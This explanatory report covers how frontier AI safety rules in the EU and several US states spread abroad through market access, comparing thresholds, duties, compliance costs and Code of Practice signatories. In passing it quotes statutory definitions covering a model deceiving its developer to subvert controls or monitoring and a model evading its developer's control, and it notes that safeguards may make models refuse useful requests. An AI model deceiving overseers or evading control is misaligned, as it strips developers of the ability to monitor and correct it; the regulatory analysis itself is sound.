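# How frontier AI safety standards spread through access to markets

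## Frontier AI safety standards and four ways they cross borders

Frontier AI safety standards are rules for how developers of the most capable AI models assess and reduce severe risks. Governments write binding standards for their own territory, but companies sell the models across much of the world. Suppose a company in San Francisco wants to offer a new model in the European Union. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires the company to test the model for severe risks, reduce any it finds and document the work. If the company then releases the same model in a country with no such law, users there may be safer too. They gain little from the EU law if the company fixes a problem only in the European version, or if it would have done the same work anyway.

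A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators often use the amount of training computation or the developer's revenue as a stand-in. A frontier safety standard is a law, code, technical standard or company policy on how a frontier developer must assess and reduce severe risks. Market access is the legal and practical ability to sell or offer a product in a jurisdiction.

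In the EU, the duties begin when a provider places a model on the market, which means making it available there for the first time. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act after the amendments of July 2026, shows that the Act still covers providers based outside the EU. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as placed on the market when it is offered as a download, through a cloud service or through an API (a connection that lets other software call the model), or when it is integrated into an application. The FAQ also counts a developer's internal use of a model if that use is essential to a service for outsiders or affects the rights of people in the EU.

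New York restricts access more directly. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, even in part, without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers names, addresses, major owners and contact persons, so filing it involves no judgement on whether the model is safe. A company that fails to file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day. Because the ban also covers development, the state has leverage over a company with a laboratory there even if the company has no customers there.

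### Laws, codes, technical standards and company frameworks

The four kinds of standard differ in who writes them and in what happens to a company that ignores them. A legislature passes a law, and a public authority can penalise a breach. A code can give companies one way to comply with a law. For example, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but Article 55 of the EU AI Act lets providers rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. A harmonised standard is a detailed technical specification that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. It offers more legal protection than the Code because a provider who follows it is presumed to have met the duties it covers. A provider who uses neither must show the Commission an adequate alternative means of compliance.

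A safety framework is a document a developer publishes to explain how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its models. Developers began writing these voluntarily. The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) states in its findings that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. The law requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must also describe the company's approach to incorporating national and international standards, so the law can bring technical standards into a company's practice without naming them.

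The developer still sets the thresholds at which it treats a model as dangerous and chooses the mitigations. A government that copies this kind of law therefore requires developers to make disclosures and keep their commitments, but sets no fixed level of safety. New York and Illinois both allow civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one. Violations include a developer breaking its own framework. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the lowest level at which these duties apply, the maximum penalty for a first violation is 0.2% of revenue.

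### What the main rules require

The EU AI Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models concern systemic risk. This is risk from a model's high-impact capabilities that can spread at scale, through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Under *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, and it can change the threshold.

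Article 55 gives the providers of these models four duties. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level from the model's development, release or use. They must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for such models, "without undue delay". They must protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* also lists a duty to notify the Commission.

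The Code of Practice turns these broad duties into specific documents. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to adopt a company-wide framework for handling systemic risk and to send the AI Office a report on each covered model. The report in the opening example would most likely be one of these model reports.

California, New York and Illinois share a template that differs from the European one. All three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would therefore fall under the EU's presumption but outside all three state laws. The states also divide developers by size. Any frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report with a new model and report critical safety incidents. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500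 million including affiliates, must also publish a framework, summarise their risk assessments and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from internal use.

The state laws cover a narrower set of harms. They share the term "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Unlike the EU's definition, the states' definition does not include harm to fundamental rights.

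| Rule | Threshold | Risks covered | Outside audit | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Over 10^25 operations (presumption); no revenue test | Large-scale harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society | No audit clause in Article 55 | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500 million revenue | Catastrophic risk | Not required | 1 January 2026 |
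| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Catastrophic risk | Not required | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Catastrophic risk | Yearly, by an independent third party | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |

Some of these laws take effect in stages. The EU AI Act's *Article 113* applies the chapter on general-purpose models from August 2025 but delays the article on fines by a year. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law of July 2026, postponed obligations for "high-risk" systems, the Act's separate category for AI in sensitive settings such as hiring. It did not change when the frontier duties start. SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*,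 the enacted form of SB 315, starts the filing duty when the Act takes effect in January 2027 and the framework and audit duties a year later. Its clause on transparency reports has no separate date, so it appears to apply from January 2027. As of October 2026, frontier developers are subject to the European and Californian rules, but the other two states' duties have not yet begun.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that the audit is the largest difference among the states. California and New York require a company to describe how it uses third parties to assess risk, but let the company decide how much to involve them. Illinois requires an auditor to check each year whether the developer has complied with the law's section on frameworks and transparency. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, payment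 may not depend on the result, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The audit covers the developer's internal controls, but the law does not require the auditor to judge separately whether the model is safe to release.

Reporting deadlines differ too. Illinois and New York give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Their shared definition of a critical safety incident excludes many near misses because it mostly requires actual harm, such as death or injury after someone steals a model's weights (its trained parameters). The exception is when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring,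 if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to elicit it.

### The California and Brussels effects

Two older ideas explain why people expect such rules to spread. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel used the term California effect for the way a large market with strict rules leads its trading partners to tighten theirs. The name comes from California's limits on car emissions, which carmakers had to meet to sell there and which other US states later adopted. Vogel argued against the common fear that trade pushes governments into a race to the bottom. In a 2012 article, "The Brussels Effect", the legal scholar Anu Bradford introduced that term for the spread of EU rules through the pull of the EU market. She argued that the effect depends on conditions including a large market and products that firms would rather not make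 in separate versions.

Bradford describes two kinds of spread. In de facto diffusion, firms apply one jurisdiction's rules in places where the law does not require it, as when a developer runs its European risk tests on every model it releases anywhere in the world. In de jure diffusion, other governments write similar rules into their own law, as when a parliament outside Europe enacts a version of Article 55.

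The labels can mislead for AI. California's influence on New York's frontier law is a California effect in Vogel's sense only if the pull of California's market helped to produce it. New York's legislature may instead have used California's text because it was convenient. De jure diffusion therefore has to be divided further by motive, and a complete account also has to include knowledge that spreads without any rule. That makes four channels, and each should leave different evidence.

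### What would show each channel at work

**Firms extend a rule.** A developer may apply one market's rule everywhere because it is cheaper to run one testing programme and ship one version of a model than to maintain two. Evidence for this channel would be a change in practice that follows the rule and reaches customers in places where no law requires it. Uniform treatment of all customers is weak evidence by itself, since many developers had safety frameworks before any legislature required them. If a rival with no European customers made the same change in the same months, the EU market is a poor explanation. It would also count against this channel if a developer offered one version or practice in the regulated market and another elsewhere.

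**Governments adopt a rule for access.** A government copies a foreign standard so that its exporters can keep or win customers abroad. Exporters would probably lobby for the rule, and ministers would probably cite trade when proposing it. Above all, the foreign market has to offer something in return. The clearest offer is recognition, where one jurisdiction accepts another's rules, tests or certificates in place of its own. The US state laws contain a domestic version of this. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's, and developers can then satisfy the state's reporting section by following the federal rule. Illinois will accept a federal substitute only if it also requires comparable independent audits.

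Article 55 contains no such offer to other countries. A provider could present work it did under a foreign law as an "alternative adequate means" of compliance, but the Commission would assess it case by case. A government that copied the article today would not exempt its companies from any European duty by doing so. This makes it harder to believe, without further evidence, that a government would copy it to gain market access.

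**Governments imitate or learn without an access motive.** The signs are shared wording, open acknowledgement of the law being copied, and no trade advantage for the copier. California, New York and Illinois fit this description fairly well. Their definitions of catastrophic risk match almost word for word, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the amendments to New York's law as an alignment with California's. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, SB 53, he presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's companies gained no new access to California's market. Legislators may also have wanted to spare developers conflicting paperwork, which is a partly commercial motive. New York's shorter deadline and Illinois's audit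 requirement suggest that legislators there studied the original law and wanted it to do more.

**Developers copy safety knowledge.** Safety knowledge means methods, test designs and findings about making AI safer, and one developer's use of it doesn't leave less for others. A developer can repeat a published test without a foreign regulator's permission. The best evidence of copying would be a developer that adopts a method from abroad, and cites it or reuses its test code, despite having no customers in the regulated market and no legal duty at home.

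Laws can increase or restrict this supply of knowledge. Under the state statutes, frameworks, risk summaries and, in Illinois, audit reports appear on public websites, where developers in any country can read them, although companies may redact trade secrets and security details. Confidentiality rules cover the information, including trade secrets, that authorities obtain under Article 55. The states exempt individual incident reports from public-records requests and publish only anonymised, aggregated accounts. California's first is due from January 2027, New York's from January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029.

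## When a developer applies one market's rules everywhere

When a new duty takes effect in the EU, a developer that sells there can leave the market, offer a compliant version in the EU and another version elsewhere, or offer the compliant version everywhere. De facto diffusion happens only when developers choose the third option, even though the law would let them treat customers outside the EU differently.

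A company can make this choice separately for each product and each duty. It might delay one model in Europe while selling its others there, or run a European risk test on every model while showing a legally required notice only to European users.

### Five conditions for a Brussels effect

Bradford argued in *Exporting Standards* (2014) that the Brussels effect needs no treaties or sanctions. In a 2021 interview, *The European Union in a globalised world*, she set out five conditions that must all hold. Among them, the jurisdiction needs a consumer market so large that few global companies can afford to give it up. It needs regulatory capacity, meaning institutions with the skill and legal power to write and enforce rules. It also needs the political will to make those rules strict, which she said the US had lacked since the early 1990s.

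The other two conditions concern what the jurisdiction regulates. One is that the target must be inelastic, meaning it cannot easily leave the jurisdiction. Investors can shift money abroad when financial rules tighten, but consumers are unlikely to emigrate to use a less regulated chatbot.

The last condition is non-divisibility, which means that a company cannot profitably keep different standards in different markets. Bradford said this condition best explains why companies follow one rule worldwide in some areas and take advantage of laxer rules in others. The obstacle can be legal, as when two global companies want to merge. They cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another, so a single strict competition authority can affect the whole deal. The obstacle can also be technical, as when a company cannot easily separate its services by where users live. Or separation may be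 possible but too expensive, because the company would lose the savings from making one product at scale. Some companies could afford to separate their products but choose not to, because they do not want to signal to other customers that Europeans get better protection.

### How the conditions fit AI

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) adapted this theory to the AI Act, then still a draft, and predicted de facto diffusion for parts of it. Its most detailed analysis covers the rules for high-risk applications, because the Commission's draft had no separate duties for frontier models.

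They argued that a large market is not enough, and that the same companies must also sell both inside and outside the EU, because otherwise no company can apply the rule abroad. EU chemicals law had a strong effect abroad because chemical companies sell worldwide, but EU rules on metals had little effect because that industry is mostly regional. It also helps if a few large companies dominate the market. Each can spread the fixed cost of compliance over more sales, and they can more easily agree on the same approach, as Google and Facebook did when they applied the EU's code on online hate speech worldwide. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, warned against assuming that AI will be as concentrated as the internet economy. His warning has less force for obligations on frontier AI developers, because few companies can pay for frontier training runs.

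Regulatory capacity matters partly because poorly drafted rules make it more expensive to stay in the market. The draft Act required training data to be "free of errors and complete", which is close to impossible if read literally. Enforcement also matters, because a company that expects it to be weak has less reason to comply, even inside the EU. Siegmann and Anderljung cited a 2021 report by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which found that 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland remained unresolved. The AI Office supervises frontier models centrally, so enforcement of the frontier duties depends less on any one national authority. Political pressure could still weaken enforcement. Crum reported in August 2025 that the Commission was considering pausing implementation of the Act, after pressure from the US government and from European companies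 and politicians. The frontier duties nevertheless kept their start dates.

A rule can only change practice abroad if it is stricter than foreign rules on at least one point. The EU has a lower computing threshold and a wider definition of risk, and Illinois requires outside audits. A developer that wanted one worldwide programme would therefore have to combine the strictest parts of several laws, which works as long as the laws are compatible. A developer can meet every state's reporting deadline by keeping to the shortest one, but it could not offer the same product everywhere if one country banned a feature that another required.

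Siegmann and Anderljung considered inelasticity among customers inside and outside the EU. Inside the EU, it depends on how many customers a developer loses if compliance makes the product more expensive or less useful. Customers outside the EU may have more alternatives, because they can switch to a rival that does not follow the European rule. A developer could not escape the EU's duties by moving its laboratory, because those duties depend on where it sells.

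Siegmann and Anderljung replaced non-divisibility with the cost of differentiation, because most companies could separate their products if they paid enough. In AI, this cost depends mainly on when the two versions diverge, or "fork". Early forking means changing the training data or the model itself, so the developer must then maintain two systems. Late forking means changing something near the user, such as a setting or an on-screen message. Tesla did this when it used a software update to limit its Autopilot driver-assistance system only in Europe.

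### Comparing the cost of one version and two

A simple comparison captures the choice. Let c_R be the cost of complying only in the regulated market, and d the cost of keeping two versions. Let c_G be the cost of complying everywhere, and b any gain in customers' trust from doing so. Two versions cost c_R + d, and one version costs c_G − b. The cost of serving the regulated market is the smaller of these two sums:

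minimum of (c_R + d) and (c_G − b)

The company leaves the market if its profit there, before these costs, is below this minimum. If it stays, it chooses one version for all markets when the extra cost of extending the rule abroad (c_G − c_R) is less than the cost of separation plus the gain in trust (d + b).

The table uses invented figures in $ million, with c_R at 40, c_G at 70 and b at 0.

| Case | Profit in regulated market | Cost of separation (d) | Two versions | One version | Choice |
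|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large market, costly separation | 300 | 50 | 90 | 70 | One version |
| Large market, cheap separation | 300 | 5 | 45 | 70 | Two versions |
| Small market, cheap separation | 30 | 5 | 45 | 70 | Leave |
| Medium market, costly separation | 60 | 50 | 90 | 70 | Leave |
| Medium market, cheap separation | 60 | 5 | 45 | 70 | Two versions |

The first two rows differ only in the cost of separation. A developer might face the higher cost if it had to train a second model, and the lower cost if it only had to switch on an output filter for European users. An output filter is software that checks a model's answers and blocks some of them.

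The two medium-market rows show a trade-off for the regulator. If a company can cheaply limit the safety measures to Europe, it stays in the market and European customers get the product and its protections, but customers elsewhere gain nothing. A regulator could extend protection abroad by requiring measures that are hard to limit to Europe, at the risk of losing companies that earn little there.

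Some compliance costs are fixed, such as writing a procedure or designing a test, while others rise with the number of customers. Suppose extending a duty abroad costs v per customer and the developer has n customers outside the regulated market. Then c_G − c_R is v × n, and the developer chooses one version if v × n < d + b. For a test that the developer runs once per model, v is close to zero, so even a small cost of separation favours one version. For human review of users' conversations, v is much higher. Siegmann and Anderljung gave the example of content moderation at Facebook, which by one 2021 estimate had between 15,000 and 35,000 moderators. They expected the number of moderators to grow almost in proportion to the customer base unless companies could automate the work.

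The trust term, b, is the hardest to estimate. Crum argued that AI companies cannot create enough trust by themselves, so regulation can help by vouching for their products. There is some precedent in physical goods. Siegmann and Anderljung noted that buyers in Australia and New Zealand treat the EU's CE safety mark as a sign of quality. In the second row of the table, a gain of more than 25 would bring the company back to one version. But b can also be negative. If a European safeguard makes a model refuse useful requests, some foreign customers will prefer a competitor. Customers also cannot reward compliance they know nothing about, so a confidential report to a regulator probably adds little to b.

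### How much the European market is worth

Whether a developer leaves or stays depends on what it earns in Europe, but the available estimates cover the whole AI market. Siegmann and Anderljung used three methods to estimate the EU's share of that market globally and concluded that it was probably at least 15%. Figures from IDC, a market research company, put European spending on AI in 2021 at about $17 billion out of $85 billion worldwide, or 20%, though this includes countries outside the EU, such as Norway and Switzerland. The Commission assumed that the EU's share of AI would match its share of software, which gave about 22%. The third method used the EU's share of world economic output, which gave 15%.

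These numbers are a weak guide to frontier AI in 2026. They describe the market before ChatGPT, and the IDC figure counts investment in developing AI as well as deploying it. None of them measures the share of leading developers' revenue or users that is in Europe. Even revenue data would not be enough, because the comparison depends on profit, and the cost of running a model for European customers could take up much of the revenue.

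Frontier compliance costs are largely fixed, so the largest developers should have a much stronger incentive to stay in the EU market than a new company with few European customers. As a rough illustration, a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the level at which the fuller US state duties begin, would take in $75 million from the EU if 15% of its revenue came from there. Its EU profit before compliance costs would be lower, so a duty costing tens of millions of dollars could drive it out. A developer with $20 billion in revenue and the same EU share would take in $3 billion there and could easily absorb the cost.

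A large market outside the EU gives a developer more to gain from avoiding duplication, but it also makes any duty whose cost grows with use more expensive. Siegmann and Anderljung judged that, on balance, a larger foreign market makes a Brussels effect less likely, because the company can spread the fixed cost of a second version over more sales.

### Which duties a developer can confine to one region

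A developer can confine some of a frontier AI law's duties to one region much more easily than others. The entries below are estimates based on how each duty works.

| Duty | Where two versions would separate | Extra cost of applying it worldwide | Can a developer confine it to the EU? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training choices | In the data or the model | Low, unless the model becomes less useful | Rarely worth the cost |
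| Weight security | At each site that stores the weights | Rises with the number of sites | No, if the same weights are stored elsewhere |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Nowhere, if the model is the same | Close to zero | Not the findings, but perhaps the fixes |
| Safety framework | In the company's release decisions | Low | Yes, but awkwardly |
| Reports to a regulator | After the tests | Small | Yes |
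| Output filters | After the model writes an answer | Rises with use | Yes |
| User notices | On the screen | Close to zero | Yes |

#### Training choices

Suppose a developer removes texts on engineering dangerous viruses from its training data. To limit this change to Europe, the developer would have to train a second model on the full data, then test and maintain both. Training a second model becomes more expensive as training runs grow. Siegmann and Anderljung cited an estimate that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, cost about $4.6 million to train, and noted that the computation used for leading models had been doubling roughly every six months since about 2010.

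Separate versions are cheaper if the developer makes them through fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples), because it can train one expensive base model and adjust it in two ways. In a 2022 debate, published in Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Transkript zur SNV Policy Debatte "Der Brüssel-Effekt"*, Anderljung likewise contrasted retraining a model from scratch with changing a filter on its outputs. He also warned that a rule requiring training on European data would undermine a global effect, since the company would have to build a separate model for Europe anyway.

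Article 55 of the AI Act lets developers choose how to mitigate systemic risks, and their choice affects whether the rule changes what users outside Europe get. A developer might reduce a risk by removing data before training, which would affect every user, or by adding a filter, which it could limit to Europe. If the AI Office accepts the filter as sufficient, the developer can choose the cheaper method, and the rule may have no effect abroad. If the AI Office finds that users can easily bypass the filter, the developer may have to change the model itself, and customers elsewhere are then more likely to benefit.

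#### Weight security and dangerous-capability tests

Weight security is hard to limit to one market because a thief who copies the weights from a poorly protected data centre outside Europe has the same model as one who steals them from a well-protected site inside it. The EU duty also concerns the security of the model itself, so a developer would struggle to argue that protecting only the European copy was adequate. Part of the cost rises with the number of sites, since each one needs guards, access controls and monitoring. A company might respond by storing the weights in fewer places.

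When a developer tests a model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, the result holds wherever the company offers that model. Repeating the test for another country would add little. But if the developer tests a complete product, including its filters, a good result for the European version would not show that a version without those filters is safe.

A developer could still act on the finding only in Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung argued that this could be legally risky, because a US court might ask why a company that knew about a fault in its European product left the same fault in its American one. They also warned that this risk could instead lead a company to separate its products and risk teams, so that a problem found in one region does not count as evidence about the other. That would be difficult for a frontier developer selling the same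 model in both places.

#### Safety frameworks and reports to a regulator

A safety framework mostly affects decisions inside the company, such as whether to start a training run or release a model. The Code of Practice calls for a company-wide framework, and a second decision process for other markets would mean more meetings, more staff and possibly contradictory conclusions. The fixed costs are also modest for a large company. A study for the Commission, cited by Siegmann and Anderljung, estimated that a new quality management system for high-risk AI would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,400 a year to maintain. A frontier framework may cost much more, but a company with billions in revenue would probably still gain little by limiting it to one region.

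A framework's promises can still differ by region. A developer could use one global process to decide that a model needs extra safeguards in Europe but can be sold without them elsewhere. Using the same framework everywhere is therefore weaker evidence that standards have spread than releasing models with the same safeguards everywhere.

Reports are easier to confine to one market. A regulator outside the EU may have no right to see the model report that goes to the AI Office, and the developer may not want to share trade secrets. But once a company has documented its tests, it can reuse much of that work for California's transparency report or for a large customer who asks about safety. Siegmann and Anderljung expected documentation to spread for this reason, provided it describes the product that foreign customers receive.

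#### Output filters and user notices

A developer that filters answers after the model produces them needs only one model, but it has to know which users are in Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung expected identifying them to be cheap because they assumed regulators would accept a good-faith check of a user's internet address or app store. If regulators punished every mistake, companies would spend more on identification, and treating European users differently would become less attractive.

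It is harder for a developer to tell where users are when it sells through other companies. An American software firm might build a model into a product with users in both Chicago and Berlin, and the model's developer may know only that its customer is American. Business customers with staff in several countries may also object if the same request works in one office and fails in another. For these customers, a uniform filter could be simpler.

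Limiting a user notice to Europe saves a developer almost nothing and costs it almost nothing, so the decision to show the notice everywhere depends on whether users elsewhere like it, ignore it or trust the product less because of it.

### Engler's case for a limited effect

Alex Engler, then a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the EU's rules to spread less. In his Brookings paper *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (2022), also about the draft Act, he agreed that the Act would affect companies abroad, but thought the effect would vary widely by product and that the EU would rarely set the rules alone.

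His clearest example of diffusion was AI in regulated physical products, such as medical devices and industrial machines. A manufacturer saves money by running one production line, so it has a reason to build every unit to the European standard. But even for these products, he thought foreign exporters, international standards bodies and other governments would influence the detailed rules. If American medical device companies help write a European standard and then follow it at home, the EU has not imposed that standard by itself.

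Engler distinguished platforms from local software in AI services such as hiring. LinkedIn runs a connected global network, so it would struggle to separate the European part of its system for recommending job candidates. A company that sells applicant-screening software may already build a different model for each employer, job and language, so it can apply the EU rules to its European models and leave the rest unchanged. Engler expected such a company to keep records the same way everywhere, because that is easy once the record-keeping system exists, but to be less likely to pay for human oversight or quality management where nobody required it.

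Engler predicted that most websites would show chatbot notices worldwide, because adding a line of text is trivial and a separate European chatbot would be a nuisance. He was less sure about phone apps, which companies often already adapt to each country. Siegmann and Anderljung thought a worldwide effect was less certain even on websites, because a company can show a notice by location almost as easily and so needs another reason, such as trust, to show it everywhere.

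Frontier models are closer to LinkedIn than to the hiring software, because a developer typically trains one general model for customers in many countries and does not already have a separate one for each. The main EU duties also depend on the model's capabilities rather than a particular use, so a developer cannot avoid the duties for a model with systemic risk just by telling customers not to use it for hiring. Under the draft, such a restriction might have worked. Siegmann and Anderljung pointed out that OpenAI's guidelines for GPT-3 banned using it to decide eligibility for credit or jobs, which could have kept the model out of the high-risk rules.

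Engler's argument is stronger for the software around the model. Filters, notices, account settings and the applications that other companies build can vary by country, much as hiring models do. The argument also applies when a company has several frontier models and sells only some of them in the EU. Thoroughly testing a model sold there gives the company no legal reason to test the others to the same standard, although it may reuse the same staff and methods. In both cases, the developer can comply with European law while customers elsewhere get a different level of protection.

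The two positions are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. In the debate published by Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, Anderljung wondered whether he and Engler agreed on the specifics and differed only in how they summarised them. Both expected rules to spread more where one system serves many countries, and less where companies already adapt their products. By that reasoning, frontier AI developers would probably use test findings and protect model weights worldwide, but might vary filters and notices by region.

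Neither paper shows that the EU would be the cause. If a company already tests every model for other reasons, its c_G is close to c_R, and one version worldwide is the cheapest choice. The EU rule may then have added only a better record of what the company already did.

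## What developers have changed under the EU's rules

Showing de facto diffusion requires evidence that the EU's rules caused a change in practice and that the change affects people outside the EU. By early December 2026, the evidence of causation was strongest for developers' dealings with regulators, such as signing the Code of Practice or answering the AI Office's questions. Those dealings alone do little for users in Brazil or Japan. Stricter tests before every release would do more, but developers had other reasons to adopt them, including California's law and promises they made before the Code existed.

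| Evidence | Does it isolate the EU's influence? | Does it reach users elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures on the Code | Well, because the Code exists to help companies comply with the AI Act | Unknown, because a signature is only a promise |
| Incident reports and answers to the AI Office | Fairly well | Very little |
| Safety frameworks from before July 2025 | Not at all, because they predate the Code | Probably |
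| Safety frameworks revised after July 2025 | Poorly, because California's law and earlier promises could explain the same changes | Probably |
| Company disclosures that cite the AI Act | Poorly | Unknown |
| Products withheld from the EU | Poorly, because other laws explain the best-known cases | No |

### Who signed the Code of Practice

The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties for general-purpose models began. *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) lists Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI among the first signatories. Google signed despite warning that the Act and the Code could slow the development and use of AI in Europe.

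In April 2026, the European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 28 companies that had signed all three chapters. By September, it listed 21. Eight companies were no longer listed and one had been added. None of the eight was a leading frontier developer, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI appeared on both lists.

Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code restricts innovation, and was still not on the list of signatories in September 2026. It must still comply with the AI Act and has to demonstrate this in some other way. Meta's decision shows that the EU could not persuade every large developer to use its preferred method, but it is little evidence of how carefully Meta tests its models.

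xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the chapter on safety and security. It accused the rest of the Code of "overreach", according to TechInformed, and must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. xAI evidently objected less to the safety commitments than to the others. One possible reason is that a company that already planned to publish a safety framework gave up little by signing that chapter.

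TechInformed found no Chinese company among the first signatories, and none was on the list in September 2026. Chinese developers that offer models in the EU have the same legal duties as Meta. The Future of Life Institute's assessment of leading developers, the *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), found that China's rules on content labelling and incident reporting give companies there stronger baseline accountability than their Western competitors on some measures. If a Chinese developer started reporting more incidents, Chinese law would be a more obvious cause than a European code it had not signed.

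A signature is good evidence that the EU influenced a company's decision, because there would be no Code to sign without the AI Act, but it is weaker evidence that the company changed its practices. According to the European Commission, the AI Office accepted that signatories might need time to carry out some measures, including those on cybersecurity. Other commitments may describe work that a company already did.

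### Company frameworks before and after the Code

Changes to safety frameworks are more likely to reach everyone, because the frameworks guide whether a company releases a model at all. But companies were writing them well before the Code. They began publishing them in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined them later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one.

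Comparing those twelve with the signatory list of September 2026 gives a rough check on the Code's role. Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed the whole Code, and xAI had signed the safety chapter. The other five, G42, Magic, Meta, Naver and NVIDIA, had published frameworks without signing any of it. These five are an imperfect comparison group because any of them that offers a covered model in the EU still has duties under the Act.

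The dates alone do not show whether the Code led companies to adopt safety frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in a November update, counted at least twelve companies with frameworks and found that over half had announced theirs in 2025. The Code appeared only in July of that year, and the Seoul promises came a year earlier, but some companies may have anticipated the Code because drafts were already public.

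*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides a useful baseline by comparing the safety and security measures in the Code's third draft with what leading companies had already promised or done voluntarily. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, published it on 11 July 2025, one day after the final Code came out.

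The Code cannot be the reason a company started using outside experts to test its models if the baseline shows that it already did so. If outside testing first appears in the company's documents in 2026, the Code is a possible reason, but a researcher would still have to check whether the company had only written down an existing practice.

Similar wording in the Code and a company's framework does not show which influenced the other. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) noted that both the Code and California's law use company frameworks. A commitment may therefore appear in both the Code and a company's framework because the Code's drafters took it from industry.

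Assessments made after the Code's publication suggest that it had not yet brought companies up to its standard. Stelling, Murray and their co-authors gave the frameworks of twelve companies low scores and found many of the commitments vague. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded in December 2025 that companies' safety practices fell short of the Code and other emerging standards. The gaps they listed included independent oversight, measurable risk thresholds and clear triggers for mitigation.

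Both assessments came about five months after the Code and eight months before the AI Office could fine anyone, so companies risked little by moving slowly. A low score on one date also does not measure how much a company has improved. A developer whose framework met 10% of the criteria before the Code and 30% afterwards would still score badly.

Changes made in 2026 are even harder to attribute, because California's law took effect in January. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that they converge on transparency, risk assessment and risk mitigation, and that nearly all also require security measures. A developer can use much of the same work to comply with both the EU's rules and California's. International standards may also have influenced developers. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks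 and Standards*, compared company frameworks with international standards for risk management and found areas where the two already converge.

Requirements found in the EU's rules but not in US state laws offer a better test of the AI Act's influence. The Act would be a likely cause if a developer began running full systemic-risk assessments on models that only the EU's lower computing threshold covers, and delayed their release everywhere until the assessments were finished. It would also be a likely cause if a developer began assessing large-scale harm to fundamental rights before every release.

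A company could also name the Code in its framework as the reason for a safeguard and apply that safeguard to every customer, which would be stronger evidence than similar wording. METR refers to the Code and SB 53 alongside the companies' policies, which helps show where they overlap, but overlap does not establish a company's motive.

Some documents clearly exist because of the EU, such as the model reports that signatories send to the AI Office. These reports are a form of differentiation because signatories give one regulator information that others do not get, even if they act on the test results worldwide.

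### Companies that cite the AI Act

Companies' disclosures about their use of AI provide wider but less precise evidence. In 2026 the Thomson Reuters Foundation analysed the disclosures of almost 3,000 companies around the world. The Brussels Times reported that nearly half of the companies that cited the AI Act had their headquarters outside the EU, with more in the United States than in any other non-EU country. The newspaper presented this as a sign that the Act was having a global effect.

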